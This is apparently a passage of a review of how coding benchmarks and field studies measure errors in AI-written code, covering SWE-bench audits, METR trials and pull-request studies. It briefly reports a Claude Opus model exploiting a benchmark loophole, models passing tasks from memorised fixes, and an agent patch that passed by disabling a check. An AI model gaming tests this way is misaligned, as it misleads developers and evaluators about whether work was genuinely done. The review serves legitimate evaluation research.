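
### Patches for real bug reports

SWE-bench is closer to ordinary maintenance work. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each, an agent receives the project's code and a real bug report, and has to write a patch, a set of edits that fixes the problem. The benchmark then checks the patch with tests the agent can't see, taken from the change the project's developers made to fix the bug. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 developers to remove tasks with unfair tests or vague descriptions, and published the remaining 500 as SWE-bench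 Verified.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined 877 passing patches from three agent systems. They first ran all of the projects' own tests and found that 68 patches (7.8%) broke something tested in files that the official grader doesn't run. The grader runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. They then used a model to search for a test on which the agent's patch and the developers' patch behave differently, and it found one for 260 patches (29.6%).

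A difference is not always an error, so Wang and colleagues studied 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 to be right. They could not decide on the other 51, because neither the bug report nor the project specified what the program should do where the two versions differed. One of these 51 patches concerned saving a chart to a file in the plotting library Matplotlib. When the chart was reloaded, the developers' version gave it access to its drawing surface and the agent's version did not.

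If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the projects' own tests but did not show up in the model's search. That makes 97 wrong patches out of 877, or about 11%, so the three systems' scores were about 6 points too high. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. Legacy systems probably produce more undecidable cases, since less of their intended behaviour is written down.

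The 11% is close to an older estimate. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a 2024 manual review of 251 patches written by an agent running GPT-4. In that review, 12.75% of the patches were wrong but passed their tests.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests, and two of the researchers read the code whenever an agent's patch and the developers' patch gave different results. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. On the 26 that belong to SWE-bench Verified, 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. On the 23 that belong to SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench that overlaps with Verified, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong. These rates are for tasks with demonstrably weak tests, so they are a poor guide to the benchmarks as a whole. The team also found that the grader misread test logs when a test's name and result were on separate lines.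 After repairing the log reader and adding the new tests, they counted 345 wrongly accepted patches across the two benchmarks.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project by some of the same researchers, searched much harder for wrong patches. It first generated tests for code near each fix that the existing tests never ran. It then asked a model for wrong patches that still passed, and generated tests to reject them. This is mutation testing with model-generated faults. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. The *UTBoost* tests had lowered the same agent's score by one point.

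The gap between one point and 16.6 shows how much the measured error rate depends on how hard researchers search for errors. The measured rate can also be too high if the new tests are unfair. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the *SWE-ABS* team inspected its new tests for all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found that tests for 53 tasks depended on details of the developers' own patch. The team revised or removed those tests, but any it missed would count correct patches as wrong.

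### Review by maintainers

Tests check only what a program does, but the people who maintain it also care how it is written. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a change into a project's code. The automatic grader had passed 265 of the patches and failed 31. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

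The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68%. METR treats the rejections as noise in human review and divides every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the automatic grader's. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches.

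The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the reported problem or broke other code, but they rejected other, working patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. This figure is therefore not a false-accept rate. Much of the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 came from patches that went from failing the tests to failing only on quality.

METR does not regard the result as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt and, unlike a human developer, no chance to respond to a reviewer. The maintainers reviewed the code without the automatic style checks and test runs they normally see, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The study's evidence that maintainers' scores are rising more slowly than test scores is weak, and it mostly disappears when METR includes only models that were the best of their time.

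### Tests that reject correct code

METR's study included 31 patches that the grader had rejected, covering 27 bug reports. The maintainers would have accepted a rejected patch for only one of those reports, which suggests that unfair rejections are rare. But larger audits have found many more, concentrated in the tasks that the best models still fail.

OpenAI stopped publishing scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% the tests required one particular implementation, in 18.8% they checked features that were not in the description, and 5.1% had other problems. In one task, from the code checker Pylint,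 the tests import a function called "get_annotation". That name is not in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails before any test runs.

The 138 tasks were the hardest in the benchmark, so 59.4% is not a fair estimate of the fault rate for the other 362. Even so, about 82 of the 138 were faulty, which is 16% of the whole benchmark without counting any faults in the rest.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) examined all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, and asked whether the tests would pass every reasonable correct fix that competent developers might write without seeing them. It flagged a task only if both models found the tests too strict. On tasks that earlier reviews had settled, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23%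 of the 500 tasks. In one of them, the description says only that a date field should stop crashing when somebody enters an enormous year, but the test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0".

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the strict tests and re-ran 2,186 rejected patches from the top 30 entries. Of these, 61% now passed, which would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each entry's score, or up to 12 points. Some of these patches are surely wrong, because looser tests also let bad patches through. When the researchers had the model loosen tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the rejected patches passed.

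The correction in *SWE-ABS* lowered the scores of 30 leading agents by an average of 14.6 points, and this one would raise them by 7 to 12. The two figures can't simply be added, because a patch that passes the loosened tests may fail the stricter ones. Some of the errors cancel out, so a score on SWE-bench Verified may be closer to the truth than either audit alone suggests, but that doesn't help a programmer judge a particular patch.

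### SWE-bench Pro and newer benchmarks

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks involve larger changes in four programming languages. The best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published later in 2026, reports that agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and that a parallel review with five engineers per task found 34.1%. Overly strict tests were again among the main faults. Tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix affected 4.1% of tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. The audit's first filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it was probably better at finding strict tests than weak ones. Aggarwal and Hu's method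 flagged 35% of the same tasks as having tests that were too strict.

Only incorrect code can pass one of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a bug in a project called Flipt that made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". The developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the fix. Those tests pass only if "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" is false, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails. Charoosaei and colleagues found model-written tests that enforced faults in the same way, but people wrote the Flipt test.

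In May 2026, the company Datacurve measured how often benchmark tests accept wrong code and how often they reject correct code. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 30 from its own benchmark, DeepSWE. It ran ten model configurations three times on each task and had another model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The SWE-bench Pro tests accepted wrong code 8.5% of the time and rejected correct code 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

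Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result, and a model acting as judge can be wrong, but an audit by other researchers also found better tests in DeepSWE than in SWE-bench Pro. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a model to score each task's tests for strength, fairness and relevance, and people reviewed the results. The audit kept 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, 278 of 300 in a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and only 461 of 731 in SWE-bench Pro. Good tests are therefore possible, but SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro took theirs from developers who wanted to confirm a fix they had already written. Such tests may be poor at telling other correct fixes from wrong ones. Most tests in a company's old system were written for the same reason.

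### The mistakes that tests miss

The audits classify errors differently, so there is no single ranking, but several kinds recur. The most common kind in the sample by Wang and colleagues was a patch that fixed the reported problem but broke something unrelated, which accounted for 11 of the 22 wrong patches. One of these was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. In a certain mode, SymPy failed to create ordinary points because a check wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary numbers. The agent turned the check off in that mode, which removed the error but also let SymPy accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The developers had corrected the check itself.

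Another 6 of the 22 patches worked for some legitimate inputs and failed for others. A typical cause is an untested combination of inputs. In the charting library Seaborn, the task was to handle missing data in two inputs, *x* and *y*. One agent's patch passed the official test, in which both inputs had gaps, but raised an error when only one did. Untested data types cause similar failures. In a task from the web framework Django, the code gives a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The tests used a text password, so 25 patches passed that would fail if the password were set as a number.

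Speed is a third weak spot, at least in programming competitions, where a program has to finish within a time limit. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *HARDTESTGEN* that 30.0% of models' wrong programs failed because they ran too long, compared with 14.9% of wrong human ones. Their example is a program that adds up the distances from every point in a branching network to its root. Walking each path separately is fast enough on random networks, whose paths are short, but too slow on one long chain, which random tests will almost never produce. An old overnight batch job could have the same problem, unnoticed until the number of customers grows.

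Some errors need conditions that ordinary tests don't create. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues mention an error that remained in a search routine in Java's standard library for nearly a decade because it appeared only with extremely large lists. Their other examples are two processes that interfere with each other only under load, and a record that a power failure leaves half written.

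### Passing without solving the task

An agent can also pass the tests without doing the work they are meant to measure. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve's audit caught a Claude Opus model exploiting a loophole in a benchmark. A model may also remember the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (6% of the benchmark) that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter that the description never asks for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's published release notes. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks.

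The resulting patches may be correct, but the score is still misleading because the model had read the solution rather than worked it out. Such memory doesn't help with a private billing system that was never on the internet, so scores on famous open-source projects probably overstate how well a model would do there.

### Weak tests in training

Competition problems allow a cleaner measurement of false accepts than bug reports, because the competition websites give an official verdict on any program. A study by He and colleagues used 1,253 of these problems and had three models write ten programs for each. They compared the official verdicts with those of the existing TACO test suite and a suite of their own. To build theirs, they asked a model to describe plausible but flawed solutions and then to write programs that generate inputs on which those solutions fail. The expected outputs came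 from human solutions that agreed with one another. The table shows the share of programs passing each suite that were wrong, for the weakest and strongest of the three models.

| Difficulty of the problem | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, TACO tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, stronger tests | GPT-4o, TACO tests | GPT-4o, stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (beginner) | 4% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 24% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
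| 3 | 46% | 29% | 9% | 6% |
| 4 and above | 82% | 44% | 37% | 18% |

These are 2024 models, and current ones would do far better on the same problems. The earlier formula predicts this pattern, though, and it would hold for any model near the limit of its ability. The stronger tests wrongly rejected few correct programs, accepting 92% to 96% of them, depending on the model, compared with 75% to 79% for TACO.

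He and colleagues then tested whether this affects training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests deciding the reward and once with their own, and evaluated it on 105 new problems. Before training, the model solved 59 problems at least once in ten attempts. It solved 60 after training with TACO's tests and 68 after training with the researchers' own. Its success rate on a single attempt was 38.5% before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% after training with the researchers' own. Training with TACO's tests therefore left the model about where it started. With one training run for each suite and 105 problems, the differences on a single attempt could easily be chance. The difference over ten attempts is more convincing but is only eight problems.

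### The limits of a stronger suite

Any audit that relies on extra tests can also miss rare errors, just as random billing records can miss the exempt accounts. Amrollahi and colleagues describe the history of coding benchmarks as a cascade, in which researchers publish a benchmark, models come close to a perfect score, somebody finds errors in the passing programs, and researchers release a stricter version. HumanEval and SWE-bench have both gone through this process. Adding tests reduces the number of remaining errors, but no finite number of tests can show that none are left.

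A stricter suite also needs a reference for correct behaviour, usually the developers' own fix. It can't detect an error in that reference, such as HumanEval's rejection of 31 December, and it can't settle the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues had to leave undecided.

These benchmarks also consist mostly of exercises and actively maintained open-source projects, which have far more tests than a typical legacy system. If 8% to 20% of passing patches are wrong in these benchmarks, the share is probably higher in systems with few tests, but none of these audits measured that.

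Amrollahi and colleagues looked for stronger evidence than tests by asking for proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for 189 small exercises, each with a precise mathematical specification, and 142 of the programs passed their tests. The model then had up to 50 attempts to prove each of these correct and, if that failed, 50 more to prove it wrong. It proved 29 correct and none wrong. The other 113, about four in five, may well be right, since failing to find a proof is no evidence of a mistake, but the tests remained the only evidence that they were.

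## Error rates in generated code in real projects

Benchmarks include tests that grade every patch, but most changes that agents make to real projects have no such tests. Researchers therefore look for other signs of error, such as a reviewer's objection, a later fix, a warning from a code-scanning tool, or the extra time a developer spends cleaning up.

These signs can conflict for a single change. For example, the rewritten late-fee routine leaves out the exemption for accounts starting with 9, but no test fails if none covers such an account. A scanner flags nothing because the new code is tidy, and a reviewer may not know the rule. Researchers then see the mistake only if a customer complains and somebody corrects the routine during data collection. A scanner may also flag code that works, and a maintainer may reject a correct patch for lack of time. "Error rate" therefore means something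 different in almost every field study.

### METR's randomized trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests in advance, and a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether AI was allowed, so the tasks where it was allowed did not differ systematically from the others. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now several generations old.

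Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%.

The trial measured time, some of which went to correcting errors. The projects had high standards, so developers had to fix the AI's mistakes before their work could be merged. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most reported making major changes to clean it up. Reviewing and cleaning AI output took 9% of their time. The finished pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI, so comparing only merged code would have shown little difference.

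In August 2025, METR began a larger follow-up experiment with newer tools, which collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR calls these results very weak evidence for the size of the change, because the developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI. Some also ran several agents at once, which made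 it hard to record the time spent on each task.

METR concludes that the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. A later re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speedup of 6% and obtains 20% after filling in values for the missing tasks and developers. It deliberately uses values that lean towards high speedups, so 20% shows how far selection could move the result and is not a best guess. Selection had also affected the first trial. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* describes how one participant withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended new work.

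The trials are therefore good evidence that AI slowed these experts down in early 2025, but they don't reliably show how much it helps now. Neither trial measured how many errors remained after the code was merged.

Earlier company trials did not count errors either. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. The trials covered 4,867 developers, a random subset of whom received a tool that suggests code as they type. Developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 points, but that count includes any tasks that somebody later had to redo. Microsoft sells such a tool, and its researchers co-wrote the paper.

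### Projects that adopted Cursor

To study effects that build up over months, researchers have compared whole projects. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, used the configuration files that Cursor users can leave in a project to identify 806 open-source projects that began using Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that had no such files and compared how the two groups changed over time, which removes differences that existed before adoption.

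In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but that gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, rose by 30% and stayed high. Code complexity rose by 42%.

The rise in warnings is weaker evidence of bad code than it seems, because the adopters' codebases had grown and larger codebases have more warnings. When the researchers accounted for size, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, although complexity was still 9% higher than in comparable projects. Many warnings also concern style or structure rather than errors, and an error like the missing late-fee exemption would produce no warning.

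Complexity matters more for the future of a project. According to the researchers' model, doubling a project's complexity cuts the number of lines its developers add afterwards by 64.5%. This fits the worry that agents can turn new code into legacy code. Tests give little protection: in *Needle in the Repo* (2026), a maintainability benchmark by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 13.3% of results passed every functional test but had a poor structure.

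The study has two main weaknesses. A configuration file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and 382 of the adopters may also have used other AI tools. The estimates were stronger in projects where Cursor users wrote most of the code, which supports the view that Cursor caused the change. The projects were also small and young, with a median of three contributors and a median age of 521 days.

### Rejected and accepted pull requests

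Most other field studies use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. According to *VeeReview* (2026), AIDev contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, which are online stores of a project's code and its history. Researchers usually study the 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Agents opened these pull requests between December 2024 and July 2025, so they reflect the agents of that time.

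The rejection rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it is a poor estimate of the error rate because projects reject pull requests for many reasons. *VeeReview* cites a study in which projects rejected 46% of the fixes that agents proposed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a review of rejected agent pull requests in which only 35.7% reflected a clear failure by the agent.

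*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes, describes a case from crewAI, an open-source project. The AI agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated results in the text sent to a language model. An automated reviewer commented, no person approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. Counting rejections as errors would give the agent one error and the developer none, although their edits were identical.

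Acceptance is an equally unreliable sign that code is correct. Russo's *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes. In projects that received both agent and human pull requests, 9.6% of the agent ones were merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of the human ones. When agent pull requests are reviewed, the reviewer is often another agent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that, of the agent pull requests that received any review, 57.6% were reviewed only by agents and 8.1% only by people.

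A project could rely less on reviewers if agents supplied good tests with their changes. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, found that the share of agent pull requests that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Part of the rise came from a change in the mix of agents. Codex was absent from the data in January but opened about 70% of July's pull requests, and 58% of those touched a test file. Devin's share stayed at about a third throughout. Even when the task was to fix a bug, only 27% to 46% of pull requests touched a test, depending on the agent.

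Projects did not seem to demand tests. Merge rates were about the same with and without tests for four of the five agents, but for the fifth, Devin, projects merged 44% of pull requests with tests and 61% of those without. Haque and colleagues had no human comparison group. They counted files and did not measure coverage or whether the tests could detect a fault. In their figures, a careful test written from a tariff sheet would count the same as one that enforces a mistake in the old code.

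### Code that needed changing later

Several studies follow code after it is merged. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined merged pull requests by agents and by people in the same popular projects, and looked for fixes that edited any of the same files within the next 30 days. Two people labelled a sample of these fixes by whether they repaired the earlier change, and Claude Opus 4.8 then classified the rest. When the model classified a fix as a repair of the earlier change, a person agreed 90% of the time.

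Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and classified the purpose of each later change. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, used AIDev and counted any later change to a line, whatever its purpose. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of public repositories, counted reverts, where a developer undoes an entire earlier change.

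| Study | What it counts | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged pull requests followed within 30 days by any fix to the same file | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | The same, but only fixes confirmed to repair that change | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Changes later reverted (Claude Code only) | 1.1% | about 1.6% |
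| Rahman and colleagues | Lines changed for any reason by the end of 2025 | 28.0% | 34.5% |

The rates range from 1% to 35%. Agents do worse on the three measures that try to isolate fixes and better on two others. In the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (interval 1.10 to 2.39). Xia and Miller's rate of corrective changes was 1.49 times as high (interval 1.05 to 2.12). Both intervals start close to 1, which would mean no difference.

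These rates are also minimums. A fix counts only if somebody notices the error in time, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues miss any repair made in a different file or inside a larger change.

The evidence in the agents' favour also has problems. The census found that when a person fixed a bug in a file, the previous change to that file came from Claude Code only a third as often as its share of changes would predict. But the previous change may not have caused the bug. Xia and Miller's data also suggest that agents tend to work on different parts of a codebase than people. If so, people's bug fixes would mostly follow other people's changes even if agents made as many mistakes as people.

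Long-lived code is not necessarily good either. As Rahman and Shihab (2026) note in *Will It Survive?*, a line may stay unchanged because it works or because nobody has found its defects yet. For example, a late-fee routine that is missing its exemption could remain unchanged for years.

Rahman and colleagues then tested how much the results depend on methods by analysing the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to track a line that moves. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in almost all of these analyses, though the size of the difference varied. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the statistical method. Devin's code seemed to need changing sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when each line counted as independent evidence, but in only 3 when the analysis allowed for lines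 in the same project tending to change together.

The team also re-ran Xia and Miller's design on its own data. The results confirmed that agents' lines changed about as often as people's overall, but the finding that agents' code needed more corrective work depended on how the team classified the purpose of each change. The team's earlier keyword search for "auth" was meant to find security work, but it also matched "Co-authored-by", a label that agents add to their changes. This mistake doubled the measured difference between the purposes of changes to agents' and people's code.

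### How the choice of work distorts the comparison

Developers choose which work to give to agents, so overall error rates can hide a real difference between agents and people. Suppose people make a mistake in 2% of easy changes and 10% of hard ones, while agents make one in 3% and 15%. If 80% of the agents' work is easy and only 40% of the people's is, the agents' overall error rate is 5.4% and the people's is 6.8%, even though the agents are worse at both kinds of work.

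Comparing agents and people within the same project removes differences between projects but not between tasks, and the mix of tasks does differ. In the census, 55.4% of Claude Code's changes had descriptions with words typical of bug fixes, 1.32 times the human share. The human group may also include AI code that developers pasted in without leaving a trace, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

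Strict reviewers remove mistakes before code is merged, so any rate based on merged code depends on both the agent and the project's reviewers. Xia and Miller compared projects by the share of pull requests merged without review. For each additional 10 percentage points in that share, the rate at which agents' lines needed changing, relative to the rate for people's lines, was about 6% higher. This is an association, and projects that review less may differ in other ways. Together, the six project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

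### Security flaws

Unlike counts of fixes, security scanners don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. Xia and Miller ran two scanners, Semgrep and OSV-Scanner, on the files in each change before and after the edit, and counted the new findings. Semgrep searches source code for patterns that are often insecure. OSV-Scanner checks a project's outside libraries for known vulnerabilities.

Per line of code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many Semgrep findings as people and 1.51 times as many of the most severe ones. For libraries, the figures were 1.10 and 1.15. The difference in severe Semgrep findings is the largest of the four and is unlikely to be due to chance, since its interval runs from 1.33 to 1.70. However, scanners raise false alarms and miss flaws that match no known pattern, so the ratios describe findings, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

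A rate per line may understate the problem if agents write more lines per change. In a small sample from the census, an agent called OpenHands added a median of 52 lines per change, compared with 28 for people in the same projects. If agents in general wrote changes of that size, 1.51 times as many severe findings per line would mean nearly three times as many per change.

Laboratory studies of earlier tools had less consistent results. Rahman and colleagues cite two that found frequent vulnerabilities in generated code and another that found it not demonstrably worse than human code. He, Miller and colleagues describe mixed results from experiments on whether developers write more or less secure code with AI. The percentage of generated programs with vulnerabilities is hard to interpret without the same figure for human-written programs, and much of this work tested models that predate the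 current kind of agent.

### Company data and surveys

Some of the largest datasets belong to companies with a product to sell. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, had data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams by May 2026. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, reports that individual developers were producing more, but that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than output. The increase in problems is consistent with the independent studies of later fixes, but its size is harder to compare, because bugs per developer rise whenever each developer writes more code, even if the code is no worse.

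The review calls for some caution as a source because it reports that METR's follow-up left the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged, while METR's own page shows a change from 19% slower to 18% faster.

In *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, Dubach reports that DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, linked AI adoption to more frequent delivery and greater instability. Anthropic's internal study, which *Vibe Coding* also cites, found a large self-reported gain and more merged pull requests per engineer per day. Those figures measure volume, and Anthropic has an interest in them because it sells a coding agent.

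Surveys mainly show what developers believe. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. They estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR (2026) gives reasons to doubt these numbers. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group, and a first look at public work suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated. Surveys are even less reliable for measuring errors, because developers cannot report mistakes they have not noticed.

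### Old and new codebases

The best-known comparison of old and new code is by Yegor Denisov-Blanch, a researcher at Stanford. His slides for *Will AI Replace Software Engineers* (2025) describe the code histories of more than 100,000 engineers at over 600 companies. The conference summary of a related talk, *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* (2025), reports that AI raised output on average, but much of the gain depended on rework, task difficulty, and the codebase's maturity and size. It also warns that repairs to AI-written code can inflate every measure of activity.

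The most quoted figures come from CAST, a vendor of software-analysis tools that distributes the study. It gives productivity gains of up to 40% on simple tasks in new projects and 0% to 10% on complex tasks in existing ones. Because both the age of the code and the difficulty of the task differ, we cannot tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to age. Productivity is also only indirectly related to how often the code is wrong.

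METR's first trial supports the idea that established codebases are harder for AI. The projects were on average ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. Developers reported that AI did worse in large, complex projects and lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. AI also slowed them more on tasks they already knew well. But these developers knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add. Few people know a legacy system that well once its original developers have left, so AI might help more there even if it makes more mistakes.

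The follow-up does not show the same pattern. Its new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones, and gained 4%, whereas the original developers gained 18%. Because the intervals are wide and many tasks were withheld, this is weak evidence against an advantage for new code, but it does not confirm one.

Russo measured the size and age of projects directly. Projects differed greatly in how long agents' pull requests waited for a decision, but size and age accounted for less than 1% of those differences. They mattered more for merge conflicts, accounting for 11.5% of the differences that remained after adjusting for other factors. A slow decision or a rejection may reflect an error, but none of these outcomes is itself an error.

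Large codebases are harder for anyone to change. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. In one, a reviewer pointed the agent to a function that users chose more often, which was already in a file the agent had not touched. The odds of such a comment rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, with most of the rise between small and mid-sized projects. The rise was similar for human pull requests, so the difficulty is not clearly specific to agents.

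The evidence about tests is even weaker. Xia and Miller expected agents' code to need less rework in projects that changed their tests more often. Their discussion describes a trend in that direction, but their results table shows the opposite trend, with 1.90 times the relative rework in projects with more test changes (interval 0.85 to 4.26). The estimate for technical debt, their measure of accumulated shortcuts in the code, was 1.47 (interval 0.92 to 2.36). Neither result is distinguishable from chance.

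The samples also leave out most legacy systems. Xia and Miller required at least ten changes a month and dropped 17 very large projects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues required 500 stars. Neither study would include a private payroll system that three people maintain, and neither measured how often agents make mistakes in code without tests. Counting later fixes could understate the errors in such a system, because they would take longer to find and many might never lead to a recorded fix. Its measured error rate could therefore be lower than that of a well-tested project with fewer mistakes.

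## Experiments on whether a model can supply the missing check

The field studies provide no error rate for code without tests, but a team that owns such code can ask a model to write the tests. The model can choose inputs by reading the code, and a coverage tool can confirm which lines those inputs reach. The expected outputs are harder to determine, because the code alone does not show what they should be.

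### Choosing inputs and deciding outputs

Suppose a tariff sheet requires the truncation and the exemption for accounts starting with 9, but nobody on the team has seen the sheet. An agent rewrites the late-fee routine with ordinary rounding and without the exemption, and the team asks a model to test the new version. The model picks sensible balances, including 45.67, where the exact fee falls between two cents. It calculates a fee of 0.69 from the code and writes that into the test, which passes. If somebody later finds the sheet and restores truncation, the test will fail.

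The lost exemption probably gets no test. The rewrite never mentions the digit 9, so a model that reads only the rewrite is unlikely to test an account with that digit, and if it did, the test would check for the full fee. A model that read the old routine would find the condition and could easily test both branches. The version the model reads therefore affects both the inputs it tests and the results it checks for.

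Models can be good at writing inputs that expose errors. In the study by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote many of the inputs that exposed errors in GPT-4's passing solutions, although the expected outputs came from human-written programs. Models of that period did worse on larger code. In *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024), an average of 87% of defects went undetected because the generated tests did not compile. When valid tests missed a defect, about 75% of the time it was because none of them used the specific input that triggers it.

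A useless input does little harm, because a machine can discard it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a tool at Meta that accepts a generated test only if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. Most candidates fail at least one of these filters. But only the requirement to pass checks the expected output, and it compares that output with what the current code does.

### Model-written and developer-written checks

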